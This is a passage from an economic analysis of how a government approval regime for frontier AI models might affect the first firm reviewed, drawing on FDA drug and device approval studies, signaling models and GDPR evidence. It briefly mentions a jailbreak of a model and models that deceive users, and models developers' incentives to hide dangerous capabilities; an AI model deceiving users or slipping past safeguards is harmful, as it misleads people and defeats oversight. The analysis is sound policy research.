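Regulators have reason to delay approval when they know little about a product. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that guards its reputation for keeping the public safe, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the main example. Recalling a dangerous product doesn't repair that reputation, because the public has already seen the mistake. The regulator therefore treats approval as irreversible and sees some value in waiting for more evidence.

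In the model, the regulator starts with an estimate of how dangerous products usually are and updates it as test results come in. After testing for a time t, its remaining uncertainty is 1 / (1/s + t/σ²), where s is its initial uncertainty and σ² measures how noisy the tests are. It approves the product once the estimated danger falls below a threshold, which is lower when the regulator is more uncertain. A well-understood product can therefore win approval while a less familiar one with the same estimated danger has to wait. Some products never win approval, although the regulator never formally rejects any.

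Carpenter assumes that the regulator already knows how dangerous a typical product is, but officials reviewing a new class of AI model don't. The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a follower gains from what they learn. If s and σ² both equal 1 and time is measured in months, uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/4 during a three-month review of the trigger firm's model. If everything the officials learned also applied to the follower's model, its review would start at 1/4, where the trigger firm's review ended. If only half the evidence carried over, the follower's review would take a month and a half to reach 1/4.

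How much carries over depends on what the officials lacked. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* describes two kinds of uncertainty identified in research on medical devices. Technological uncertainty concerns how a product works and how the regulator will understand it. Uncertainty about "content and format" comes from a lack of guidance on what applicants must submit and how officials will assess it.

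The second kind seems to matter more for devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that pioneers waited about a third longer for approval than the firms that followed them. Technological novelty explained little of the variation in approval times, but publishing objective guidelines shortened them. This is discouraging for a trigger firm because a settled list of tests and documents helps everyone, while knowledge about the technology may not carry over to a rival's model, which may have different flaws.

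Some of what officials know never appears in published guidelines. One regulator interviewed for *Providing Value to New Health Technology* knew of no written rule on how many patients a trial of a particular device needed, and guessed that reviewers "know by experience". A follower benefits from that experience only when it applies for approval. Because the Trump administration has kept its August framework secret, AI developers may also find it hard to prepare for a review. Later applicants can probably free-ride less on the first firm than they could under published rules.

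#### When pioneers get faster reviews

Pioneers can also have the advantage. In Carpenter's model, patients with no treatment for their disease press the regulator to approve one. Once they have a drug, they press less hard for another, even a better one, so later applicants wait longer. Zucker and colleagues show in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* that regulatory capture can produce the same pattern. Stern (2013) pointed out in an online discussion that the approval process shortens a device pioneer's time alone on the market but extends a drug pioneer's.

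Frontier AI resembles both drugs and devices. Companies that wanted Mythos to repair their software had no close substitute, which made them a little like patients without a drug. Commerce let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again days before it cleared Fable 5 for the public, though this may simply have been because officials trusted organizations they knew. Most customers of a general-purpose model can use an older or rival one while they wait, so they have less reason to press for quick approval. Until the tests are settled, devices look like the better comparison.

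### What the trigger firm can gain

Officials who need a test quickly may borrow the trigger firm's own methods, and a follower then has to adapt to them. Suppose an ordinary review takes 2 months, the officials' learning adds 1 month to the trigger firm's review, and adapting adds 2 months to the follower's. A 4-month lead then grows to 5 months. In general, the lead grows if the follower needs more time to adapt than the officials needed to learn. Adapting must take even longer for the trigger firm to earn more than it would without any review. In the example where a lone seller earns 36 a month, adapting would have to take more than 3.4 months, bringing the follower's review to more than 5.4 months.

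Borrowed tests can also hurt the firm that inspired them. Officials whose first crisis was a jailbreak of Fable 5 will probably test rigorously for jailbreaks, and Anthropic's next model will have to pass those tests too.

The trigger firm also trains its compliance staff before anyone else. Followers train theirs during their first review, so the trigger firm's advantage is only being one review ahead. That advantage outweighs an extra month of waiting if it saves more than a month over later reviews, assuming a month's delay is equally harmful each time. The saving has to come before followers catch up or hire away the experienced staff, and it depends on officials not rewriting the procedure.

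Familiarity with officials may last longer. In Carpenter's model, a regulator is less uncertain about a firm that has submitted products before, and so approves its next one sooner. A familiar firm can even win approval before an unknown one when its safety record is somewhat worse than average. However, officials learn less from each submission than from the one before, so a firm's first submission gives it a real advantage while its tenth adds little.

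Anthropic and OpenAI had both been giving the government unreleased models since 2024, so familiarity would help Anthropic mainly against newcomers. Carpenter's model also treats familiarity purely as information, so it does not account for a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, where officials may know a company well and trust it less for that reason.

Buyers may also learn from the scrutiny. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, ask whether approval affects buyers' initial confidence in a product as well as its safety. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, examine how required testing can reduce buyers' uncertainty about medical devices but also raise the cost of entering the market and delay entry. They compared the United States with the European Union and found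 patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American tests.

For a frontier model, the message to buyers may be more about power than safety. A government that treats a model as too dangerous for general sale in effect advertises it. In the example with reviews of 3 and 2 months, the trigger firm earns 204. The publicity would have to raise that by about 18 percent to offset the extra month of review, and by a third to match what the firm would earn with no review.

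This works only if buyers learn something they didn't already know from published test scores. They must also credit the trigger firm in particular, and not every developer whose model the government reviews. Buyers could instead learn from a suspension that they may lose their supplier without warning.

### Showing that a rule would be cheap

A firm that would profit from a rule may have trouble persuading the government to adopt it, because officials know the firm would profit. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how such a firm might persuade them by doing more than the law requires.

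Two firms choose between a technology that harms the public and a clean one that costs more. The clean technology adds θ to firm 1's unit cost and θ + c to firm 2's, so c is firm 1's advantage in complying. Both firms know whether θ is high or low, but the government doesn't. It wants to require the clean technology only if θ is low, and at the start it thinks that is too unlikely to justify acting.

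Firm 1 would gain from the rule even if the compliance cost θ were high, so the government learns nothing from its assurances that θ is low. To convince the government, Firm 1 has to adopt the clean technology voluntarily and give up some profit while its rival keeps using the cheap one. If that sacrifice is worthwhile only when θ is low, the government can infer that θ is low and then imposes the rule on both firms.

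When the two firms compete in quantities, firm 1 gains from the rule only if c is greater than θ, which means the rule must add more than twice as much to its rival's unit cost as to its own. The earlier two-firm Cournot model has the same condition. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, c is 1/4, θ is either 0 or 1/8, and prices run from 0 to 1. If θ is 1/8, complying voluntarily reduces firm 1's profit by about 44 percent. Once the rule covers both firms, firm 1 earns 27 percent more than it did originally and firm 2 earns 86 percent less.

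A high-cost firm would therefore comply early only if profits under the rule counted for at least 1.65 times as much as profits before it, for example because the rule was expected to last that much longer. Below that threshold, only a low-cost firm complies early, so the government can trust the signal. Above it, a high-cost firm sometimes imitates a low-cost one, and the government sometimes adopts a rule that does more harm than good. In another equilibrium above the threshold, no firm complies early and the government never regulates.

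Denicolò sees the pattern in the oil company Arco and the chemical company DuPont, which both supported stricter rules for their own industries.

Voluntary compliance can also send the opposite message. In Anthony Heyes's *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion* (2005), the firms that regulate themselves are the ones with high compliance costs. They do it to reveal those costs and so win lenient treatment if a rule is later imposed. Their performance may even get worse once a rule arrives. An observer therefore can't tell from voluntary precautions alone whether a company wants a strict rule or a lenient one.

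A firm that can comply cheaply may also prefer to hide that fact. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, consider regulators who have some choice in how they enforce a rule. As Maxwell explains in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, substantial self-regulation does more to prevent a rule. But if the rule passes anyway, the firm has revealed its low costs and may become a target for strict enforcement.

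#### How well this fits Anthropic

Some of Denicolò's assumptions fit Anthropic's case. Anthropic knew more than officials did about its models and the cost of its safeguards. It gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and its chief executive called for mandatory testing. The launch of Fable 5 was probably the closest thing to Denicolò's signal, since it was meant to show that a developer could sell a Mythos-class model to the public with safeguards. If it was a signal, it failed, because the government forced the model off the market three days later.

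The April announcement of Mythos fits Denicolò's model less well. In the model, the government already knows how harmful the cheap technology is and is unsure only about the cost of avoiding it, whereas Anthropic's announcement was mainly about potential harm. News of a greater danger can also lead a government to act, but it doesn't show that complying would be cheap. It also draws attention to the danger of the announcer's own product, while firm 1's clean technology does no harm.

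The model also requires firm 1's compliance cost to be less than half its rival's, which is a strong assumption for two large developers with similar products.

Finally, the rule has to bind both firms. If the government required only the firm that volunteered to use the clean technology, firm 1 in the numerical example would keep losing 44 percent of its profit for as long as the requirement lasted. A firm that expected this would not volunteer. The June 2026 order applied only to Anthropic.

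### Whether to report a danger

The same problem affects a developer deciding whether to tell the government about a dangerous capability. In an example with invented numbers, two developers have each found the same capability in a finished model. If neither reports it, each earns 10. If one reports alone, it goes through a chaotic first review and earns 6, while its rival picks up some of its customers and earns 12. If both report, each earns 8. The table gives the developer's profit first and its rival's second.

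| Only a developer that reports is punished | Rival reports | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | 8, 8 | 6, 12 |
| Developer stays silent | 12, 6 | 10, 10 |

Each firm earns more by staying silent, whether or not its rival reports. Both also earn more when neither reports than when both do, so neither has any reason to want the arrangement changed, even though their silence harms the public.

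Now suppose that any report leads officials to test both models, and that a developer caught hiding a danger earns only 5.

| A report leads to tests of both models | Rival reports | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | 8, 8 | 8, 5 |
| Developer stays silent | 5, 8 | 10, 10 |

A developer that expects its rival to report should now report too. If it expects its rival to stay silent, it still earns more by staying silent itself, unless outsiders are likely enough to find the danger. If outsiders find it in both models with probability p, silence is worth 10 − 5p on average, and reporting is better once p exceeds 40 percent. If the government punishes only the firm that reports, p has to exceed 80 percent before a developer would report first.

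Outsiders could realistically discover a problem, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. But a business partner that has seen one report lead to a worldwide shutdown may be slower to make another.

Developers also have a commercial reason to report a dangerous capability. If announcing it brought in more than 4 in extra profit, reporting would pay even when only the developer that reports is punished. That could help explain why a company would publicize what its model can do. The incentive is stronger for dangers that also impress customers, such as skill at finding software flaws, than for those that would put them off, such as a tendency to deceive users.

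Governments can reward candor. strategy+business summarizes a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, under which companies agree to monitor their own compliance. Companies with good records received less scrutiny and "inspection holidays", while those with a history of violations needed as much scrutiny as before.

#### When silence counts as bad news

According to a well-known argument, hiding bad news shouldn't work at all. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. In equilibrium, buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavorable, so he does best to disclose everything that matters to their decision. Milgrom suggests that a similar model could describe a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator.

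Suppose there are three equally common kinds of AI model, with dangers of 0, 5 and 10. If no developer disclosed anything, officials would assume an average danger of 5. Developers of the safest kind would therefore publish their results. Officials would then put the average danger of the remaining models at 7.5, so developers of the middle kind would publish too. Officials could then infer that any developer who stayed silent had the most dangerous kind.

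Milgrom's result requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding, which includes being able to verify a claim like "I have reported everything I know". Officials can rarely verify such a claim from an AI developer, because a company that never ran a test looks the same from outside as one that ran it and withheld a bad result.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favorable ones. Officials with 30 days to examine a frontier model may well face the same limit as that buyer.

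The argument also holds only if officials treat a developer that discloses nothing at least as severely as one that reports the worst. A government that acts only after someone raises an alarm treats the silent developer more leniently, so silence remains profitable even if officials suspect the reason for it.

People may not be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told. Security officials may be warier than participants in an experiment, but in the first year of an approval regime they have had few chances to learn what a developer's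 silence meant.

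## Approval times for new drugs and medical devices

The FDA has reviewed new products one at a time for decades, and researchers have used its records to compare how long pioneers and later entrants waited for approval. Pioneers in medical devices waited much longer than later entrants, while pioneers in drugs waited slightly less.

### How the FDA reviews drugs and devices

A company tests a new drug on patients under FDA rules, then submits the results in a new drug application. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. The agency never rejects a drug permanently. If it declares one "not approvable", the company may return with more data. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) note in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* that clinical testing has traditionally taken more than half of a drug's time to market, but they measure only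 the last stage, from application to approval.

Congress extended the FDA's oversight of medical devices in 1976, and the agency sorts them into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility. A Class II device usually has to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A Class III device, such as a coronary stent, needs premarket approval based on clinical evidence. Markedly new devices start in Class III because nobody yet knows their risks. Since 1997, makers have been able to petition for a lower class.

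*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young device firms in which FDA requirements cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) covers 27 devices that the FDA approved under priority review between 2006 and 2013. The median main trial lasted three years, and the median FDA review took 15 months.

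### Devices: the pioneer's longer wait

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* examines approvals of high-risk medical devices from 1977 to 2007. In the paper, a pioneer is the first device in a new product category, and a follow-on entrant is a later device in the same category. The FDA gives each type of device a product code. The working paper covered 847 approvals under 249 codes, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

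Stern's regressions estimate how much longer a pioneer spent in the approval process than the devices that followed it. In a 2014 draft, Stern compares each pioneer with the first follow-on device in the same category, so that differences between categories don't distort the result. A heart valve and a dental implant, for example, may take different times to approve for reasons unrelated to whether either was a pioneer.

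Pioneer devices spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than follow-on devices. That works out to about 21 months for a follow-on device and 28 months for a pioneer.

Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs upwards of 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech puts the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million. The 2014 draft measured the loss against revenue instead, at about 8 percent of what a company could expect over the product's life.

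The Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the delay equals 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer could expect to sell without competition. That implies an expected head start of roughly three to four years.

#### Why pioneers waited

The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was. For example, implantable defibrillators with new product codes were delayed even though the FDA already knew the technology, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Stern concluded that there was "something more administrative in the delays", possibly in how the FDA classifies devices.

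In the 2014 draft, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent when the FDA spelled out what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. Some of that drop may be due to the FDA's familiarity with the devices, because it can probably write guidance most easily for those it already understands best.

Edwards Lifesciences' first artificial heart valve inserted through a blood vessel won approval in Europe four years before the FDA approved it. The FDA approved a later generation of these valves, from Edwards and Medtronic, only a few months after European regulators did. Experience may not be the whole reason, since the head of the FDA's device center had by then admitted that the agency had done badly at speeding patients' access to new devices.

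Small private companies, those with revenues under $500 million, accounted for 7 percent of pioneering devices and 14 percent of follow-on devices. In the 2014 draft, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. The longer wait may have deterred such firms from going first, although developing the first device of its kind probably also takes more money. Since small firms were less common among pioneers, it is less likely that pioneers waited longer simply because they were small and had little experience with the FDA.

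### Drugs: a small advantage for the first

The explanation for the drug pattern starts from Carpenter's model of a regulator that guards its reputation, in which patients press hard for a first treatment and less hard for a second. Carpenter expresses that pressure as a formula. Suppose L patients have a disease and drug number N would cure a share γN of them. The benefit the agency sees in approving that drug is then proportional to:

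γN × L × (1 − γ1) × (1 − γ2) × … × (1 − γN−1)

A new drug cannot help patients whom an earlier drug has already cured. If a disease has 100,000 patients and each drug would cure half of those who take it, approving the first drug helps 50,000 people, the second 25,000 and the third 12,500. The agency approves a drug sooner when more people stand to gain, so each drug waits longer than the one before, and the increase is largest between the first and the second.

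A later product can be approved faster than the first if it is much better. If the first drug cures 10 percent of 100,000 patients and the second cures 90 percent of the rest, approving the first helps 10,000 people and approving the second helps 81,000. The first drug's advantage also shrinks when new drugs arrive quickly, because an agency that expects another one soon has less reason to hurry.

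Zucker and colleagues, including Carpenter, tested the prediction on 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved by the FDA. They used duration analysis, which estimates how a product's characteristics affect how long it waits. Later entrants for a given disease took longer to win approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with a review 3.6 months longer. Because of the logarithm, moving from first place to second counts as much as moving from fifth to tenth.

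Zucker and colleagues also asked whether the FDA favored particular companies. The effect of entry order depended on characteristics of the disease and hardly at all on which firm had applied. This is more consistent with pressure from patients than with regulatory capture. The effect appears to have grown after the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness, but the 1992 law that made companies pay fees for reviews didn't change it.

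The same thing happened with AIDS drugs. The FDA approved the first, AZT, in 1987. Carpenter and colleagues write that political pressure for new AIDS drugs then waned considerably. Later treatments were arguably better in many respects, but until 1992 the FDA approved them more slowly than AZT.

#### How strong the drug evidence is

In the 2004 study by Carpenter and colleagues, the advantage of coming first seems to depend on which drugs are compared. The study covered 766 drugs submitted from 1979 on, including some that the FDA had not approved. The tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but the difference disappeared when they compared drugs only within broad medical categories. They argue that the categories are too crude, since "anti-infective" drugs treat both pneumonia and head lice. That is a fair point, but it is still unclear how much of the two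 months comes from entry order and how much from differences between kinds of medicine.

Densford (2015), in *Study*, reports that Stern also compared drugs and found that first entrants won approval only 1 to 2 percent faster than follow-on drugs. Carpenter's model predicts that the gap between the first drug and the second is the largest of all, so such a small difference fits it poorly. There is fairly good evidence that drug pioneers avoid the penalty device pioneers face, but only weak evidence that they have a large advantage.

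Being known to the FDA seems to have mattered more than being first. In the 2004 study, a company with about six more previous submissions than another could expect approval three months sooner, compared with a two-month difference between the first drug and the tenth. The effect of previous submissions fell by half after 1992. Lobbying had no consistent effect, and foreign companies won approval about two months faster than American ones, which is hard to reconcile with capture by the domestic industry.

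### Why drugs and devices differ

Drugs are relatively uniform and the FDA has regulated them for decades, according to FDAnews's report on Stern's paper. A company with the first drug for a disease can mostly follow the trial and application procedures used for earlier drugs. Devices are more varied and the FDA has regulated them for less time, so a company with the first device of its kind may have to help work out what evidence the agency will require.

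Patients' demand for a first treatment is another difference. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes the breakthrough therapy designation, which has given the FDA a formal way to act on that demand since 2012. Under it, senior regulators give guidance throughout the development of drugs for serious conditions that lack effective treatments. But patients' needs alone don't explain the difference, because the 27 devices that Rising and Moscovitch studied also filled unmet medical needs and had priority review, and their median review still took 15 months.

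#### Exclusivity as a reward for being first

Legal exclusivity makes finishing first more valuable, though it doesn't speed up a review. For five years after approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA generally won't accept an application to sell a generic copy. If the drug treats a rare disease, the agency won't approve the same drug from another company for that disease for seven years. Neither rule prevents a rival from getting a different molecule approved.

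A third rule rewards the first company to go through a procedure. The first generic manufacturer to challenge a brand-name drug's patents can get 180 days during which the FDA holds back generic versions from other manufacturers that make the same challenge. This rule does delay competitors that have done their own work.

Review time also uses up patent life, because a patent runs from the date of filing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that drug makers in the European Union can recover some of that time, but device makers can't. It cites a 2026 economic model in which giving Class III devices up to three extra years of protection raised companies' development effort for the European market by about 13 percent. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends on the model's assumptions.

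Many first-in-class products have no direct competitor for years. Rathi and colleagues (2023) studied therapeutic devices that were the first in their class to win premarket approval between 2001 and 2018. About two-fifths later faced a rival in the same class, on average a little over two years after the first approval. Among first-in-class drugs, 36 percent faced a rival, after a median of 40 months. For products that faced no rival, a slow review meant lost sales but didn't let a direct competitor catch up.

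### What happened when the FDA eased its reviews

Rogers studied how a market changes when the FDA makes approval easier by moving a whole type of device into a lower class. The FDA moved 12 of the types in the study, including soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It also moved many low-risk types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, mostly in batches after Congress passed new laws.

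Rogers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected device types with the change over the same years in types that kept their class. If five more firms entered the first group and two more entered the second, the estimated effect of the reform would be three additional firms. Rogers used three sets of comparison devices: those with similar histories, those that treat similar ailments, and those that the FDA reclassified later. Before the reforms, the affected and unaffected types had followed similar trends, and companies found the timing of the reforms hard to predict. Both facts make it more likely that the reforms caused the later differences.

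| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by firms new to the FDA | Up about 600% | Up 72%, measured by patents |
| Entry by established device firms | About a fivefold increase | No clear change |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change | Mostly down |

The 600 percent increase starts from a very low base. A typical device type attracted about one new firm every ten years before the change and about seven afterward. The price result comes from only 15 device types, and it is less than half as large when human coders, rather than an AI model, match the devices to medical procedures.

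After a move to Class II, the quarter of firms with the least regulatory experience increased their submissions of new devices by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced quarter. The percentages differ partly because the inexperienced firms had submitted fewer devices to begin with. The smallest companies also had the largest increases in patenting after both kinds of reform.

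These results suggest that strict review had been keeping newcomers out, much as Stigler would have expected, and that knowledge of the process stays with the firms that acquire it. In a 2023 draft, Rogers gives an example, based on an estimated learning curve, in which a firm that waits two years for its first approval would wait only one year for its second.

However, strict review protected both pioneers and established followers, as any barrier to entry does, so Rogers's findings are of little use for understanding competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. They are also based on established products. Rogers found that easing review early in a technology's life, while companies are still discovering how it fails, can increase risk.

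### What carries over to frontier AI

A delay of 7.2 months would take up much of a frontier model's commercial life. AI reviews have lasted weeks, but even a short review can take away a good part of the trigger firm's advantage, because leads are short too. If a follower's review took 30 days and the trigger firm's took 34 percent longer, the trigger firm would lose about 10 days of its lead. That is 17 percent of a two-month lead, about the same share of their time without competition that device pioneers lost.

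The 34 percent figure may not apply to AI models. Officials might need the same number of days to invent a test whether an ordinary review lasts a month or a year, in which case the first firm's extra delay would be a larger share of a short review. A general average is also a poor guide to a handful of AI reviews in which politics played a large part.

The cause of the device delay is more applicable to AI than the length of the delay. The Commerce Department issued the June 2026 order only ten days after agencies were told to develop a test for frontier models. Anthropic had no settled procedure to follow, and device pioneers waited longest in that situation. Device followers benefited from published guidance, but the government's August framework is secret, so the 40 percent reduction probably overestimates an AI follower's advantage.

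Drug pioneers' small advantage is less likely to carry over to frontier AI models. In Carpenter's model, that advantage weakens when new products arrive quickly or improve sharply, and frontier AI models do both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos in the same spring. An official who expects a comparable model within weeks has little reason to approve the first one quickly.

Publicity may also work in the opposite direction. In the 2004 drug study, 289 more *Washington Post* stories mentioning a disease were associated with a review almost nine months shorter. Those stories drew attention to patients who needed a treatment. Much of the publicity about Mythos concerned the harm it could do, which gives officials a reason to take longer, even though some companies wanted the model for their own defense.

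Government testers already know Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies can afford thorough tests of their own. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run tests before applying. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to wrongly approve large firms' products, and wrongful rejections fall mostly on small firms. The pattern reverses when testing is long. If AI works the same way, reviews of a few weeks would tend to favor both large developers over a startup.

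#### Products the studies leave out

Stern's device data and the main drug data include only products the FDA approved. Stern notes that the device result applies only to products that eventually win approval and stay on the market. If pioneers fail more often than followers, or give up during a long review, these studies understate the risk of going first.

Leaving out unapproved drugs can greatly distort such estimates. When Carpenter and colleagues added them to their data, the estimated effect of company size on approval times grew by more than 250 percent. They did not report the same comparison for order of entry, so the size of any similar error in the estimates for pioneers is unknown. This possible error is serious for an AI developer because, in mid-June 2026, Anthropic could not be sure when or whether Fable 5 would return.

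Fable 5 was also already on sale when the government acted. Drug and device companies normally wait for approval before they launch, so their records can't show how much it hurts a company to lose customers who have begun to depend on its product. E-cigarettes are a closer comparison in that respect, because they were on sale for years before the FDA demanded applications.

#### No exclusivity for the first AI model

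No US rule gives the first AI developer to pass a review a period without competitors. Such exclusivity could compensate the trigger firm for its longer wait. In the earlier example with reviews of 3 and 2 months, each month of exclusivity would earn the trigger firm another 20. One month would make up for its longer review, and 3.4 months for the whole cost of the regime. The follower would lose 16 a month, and customers would pay more while only one firm was selling.

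The main drug rules would be a poor template because they block only copies. They might stop a company from selling a model trained on Fable 5's answers, but OpenAI and Google train their own models. The 180-day rule for generic drugs would hold back independent competitors, but 180 days is half the product life that the example assumes. It would also encourage developers to rush models to the regulator to get the 180 days of protection, which could weaken their testing before submission.

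## Measured effects of compliance costs on large and small firms

Economists have also measured whether compliance costs favor large firms. The best evidence from a digital industry concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the European Union passed in April 2016 and began enforcing on May 25, 2018. The GDPR doesn't require companies to get approval before launching a product, so its effects come from costs and legal risk, not from waiting for a regulator.

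The GDPR applies to firms anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. These firms must keep records of how they use personal data, protect it, report breaches, and correct or delete it on request. Some of the compliance costs are fixed, such as employing a data protection officer, and others are variable, such as answering customers' requests. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

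### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Many vendors collect personal data, so a website can lower its legal risk by using fewer of them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites, once just before the deadline and 13 more times by December 2018.

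A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Google's share of all the links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, and Facebook's rose from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. The standard index of market concentration rose 17 percent, but it would have fallen 6 percent without Google and Facebook.

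A week after the deadline, both companies had a larger share of a smaller market, but they reached fewer websites than before the rule. Facebook's tools, for example, appeared on 49.8 percent of the sites before the deadline and 45 percent a week later.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall market concentration had returned to about their starting levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law.

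Johnson and colleagues could only compare the same websites before and after the deadline. They had no valid comparison group, because the GDPR also covered foreign websites with European visitors and some sites changed their practices for everyone. The immediate drop in vendor use is still convincing, since three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline. The later recovery is harder to interpret, because websites had been adding vendors for years and might have used more without the law. The study has no data on prices, so it can't show whether Google or Facebook became more profitable.

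The rise in concentration seems to have come from the websites' own choices rather than their visitors', since it was about as large on sites without a tool for privacy notices or consent as on sites with one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large vendors because those vendors offer better products or seem legally safer. Companies choosing an AI supplier might reason the same way, but that wouldn't necessarily help the trigger firm, Anthropic, because in June 2026 its models had just become unavailable.

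Google and Facebook did not trigger the GDPR in the way that Anthropic triggered the 2026 regime with Mythos. Privacy and competition regulators in Europe and North America were already scrutinizing both companies, and their businesses were obvious targets for the law. But the GDPR replaced an older EU directive and covered millions of firms, and no single product prompted it. Google and Facebook also had two years to prepare. Their gains are evidence about large firms that regulators watch closely, but only weak evidence about firms that provoke a rule.

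### Apps that closed or never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number available fell by about a third, from 2.8 million in late 2017 to 1.9 million a year later. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

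The apps that left together accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, as one would expect when a fixed cost drives out the products that earn least. If all that usage had moved to the remaining apps, their usage would have grown by just 3.4 percent.

The apps that never launched were a bigger loss to consumers and a bigger potential gain for established apps. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the law also discouraged some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. The results are for apps, not companies, so they don't show which developers gained or whether any of them had provoked the law.

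This study also lacks an unaffected comparison group. Janßen and colleagues compared developers in the EU with developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 percent of the EU developers' apps left the store, compared with 38 to 50 percent in the other six places. They conclude that the GDPR had worldwide effects, which is plausible because the store sells everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if something else had caused the exits.

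Google may have caused the spike in app exits itself, since it removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google changed its privacy policies either long before or long after the spike. They also found that apps asking for sensitive information were almost twice as likely to leave in the next quarter as apps that didn't. The evidence on new apps is stronger, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's App Store, which Google doesn't control.

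The decline in new apps also lasted. About 200,000 launched in the Play Store each quarter before the law, compared with about 60,000 in 2020. The longer the decline went on, though, the more likely it is that other changes in the app business contributed.

A survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019 supports the direction of these results, though not necessarily their size. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already gone out of business.

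### Data costs at ordinary firms

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used a large cloud computing provider's records on about 37,000 firms. It studied firms that used data centers only in Europe, with firms that used them only in the United States as the comparison group. Data center location is a good sign of where a firm's customers and employees are. The firms compared were in the same industry and had used similar amounts of cloud services before the GDPR. Data storage followed similar trends in the two groups until 2018. Two years later, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than the American ones, relative to where each group had started, and did 15 percent less computing.

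To turn this into a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data and computing, then calculated how much more expensive data would have had to become for firms to change their use of the two as they did. The increase was 22.4 percent on average, about 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest fifth.

Data is a small part of what most firms spend, so the effect on their total costs was minor. Variable production costs rose by 0.08 percent in manufacturing, 0.16 percent in services and 0.62 percent in software.

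If data matters equally to both firms, the gap between 29 and 14 percent just about meets the earlier two-firm model's two-to-one condition for gaining from a rule. But the gain would be tiny, because the added cost is less than 1 percent of the total. The gap is also between the smallest and largest firms, while Anthropic and OpenAI are both large.

The European firms used less data than the American ones throughout the comparison, which ended in March 2020. The sample consists of ordinary domestic firms, which are unlikely to have provoked the law. It excludes multinationals, so the study can't show how Google or Facebook fared. The study also leaves out fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms, so it probably understates their disadvantage. It infers the cost increase from how firms behaved rather than from their accounts, and about 15 percent of the estimates for individual firms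 are implausibly negative, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to statistical noise.

In some surveys that include fixed costs, complying with the GDPR cost from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. These companies paid about 41 times as much as the smaller businesses, but they can have hundreds of times the revenue.

### What AI laws cost developers

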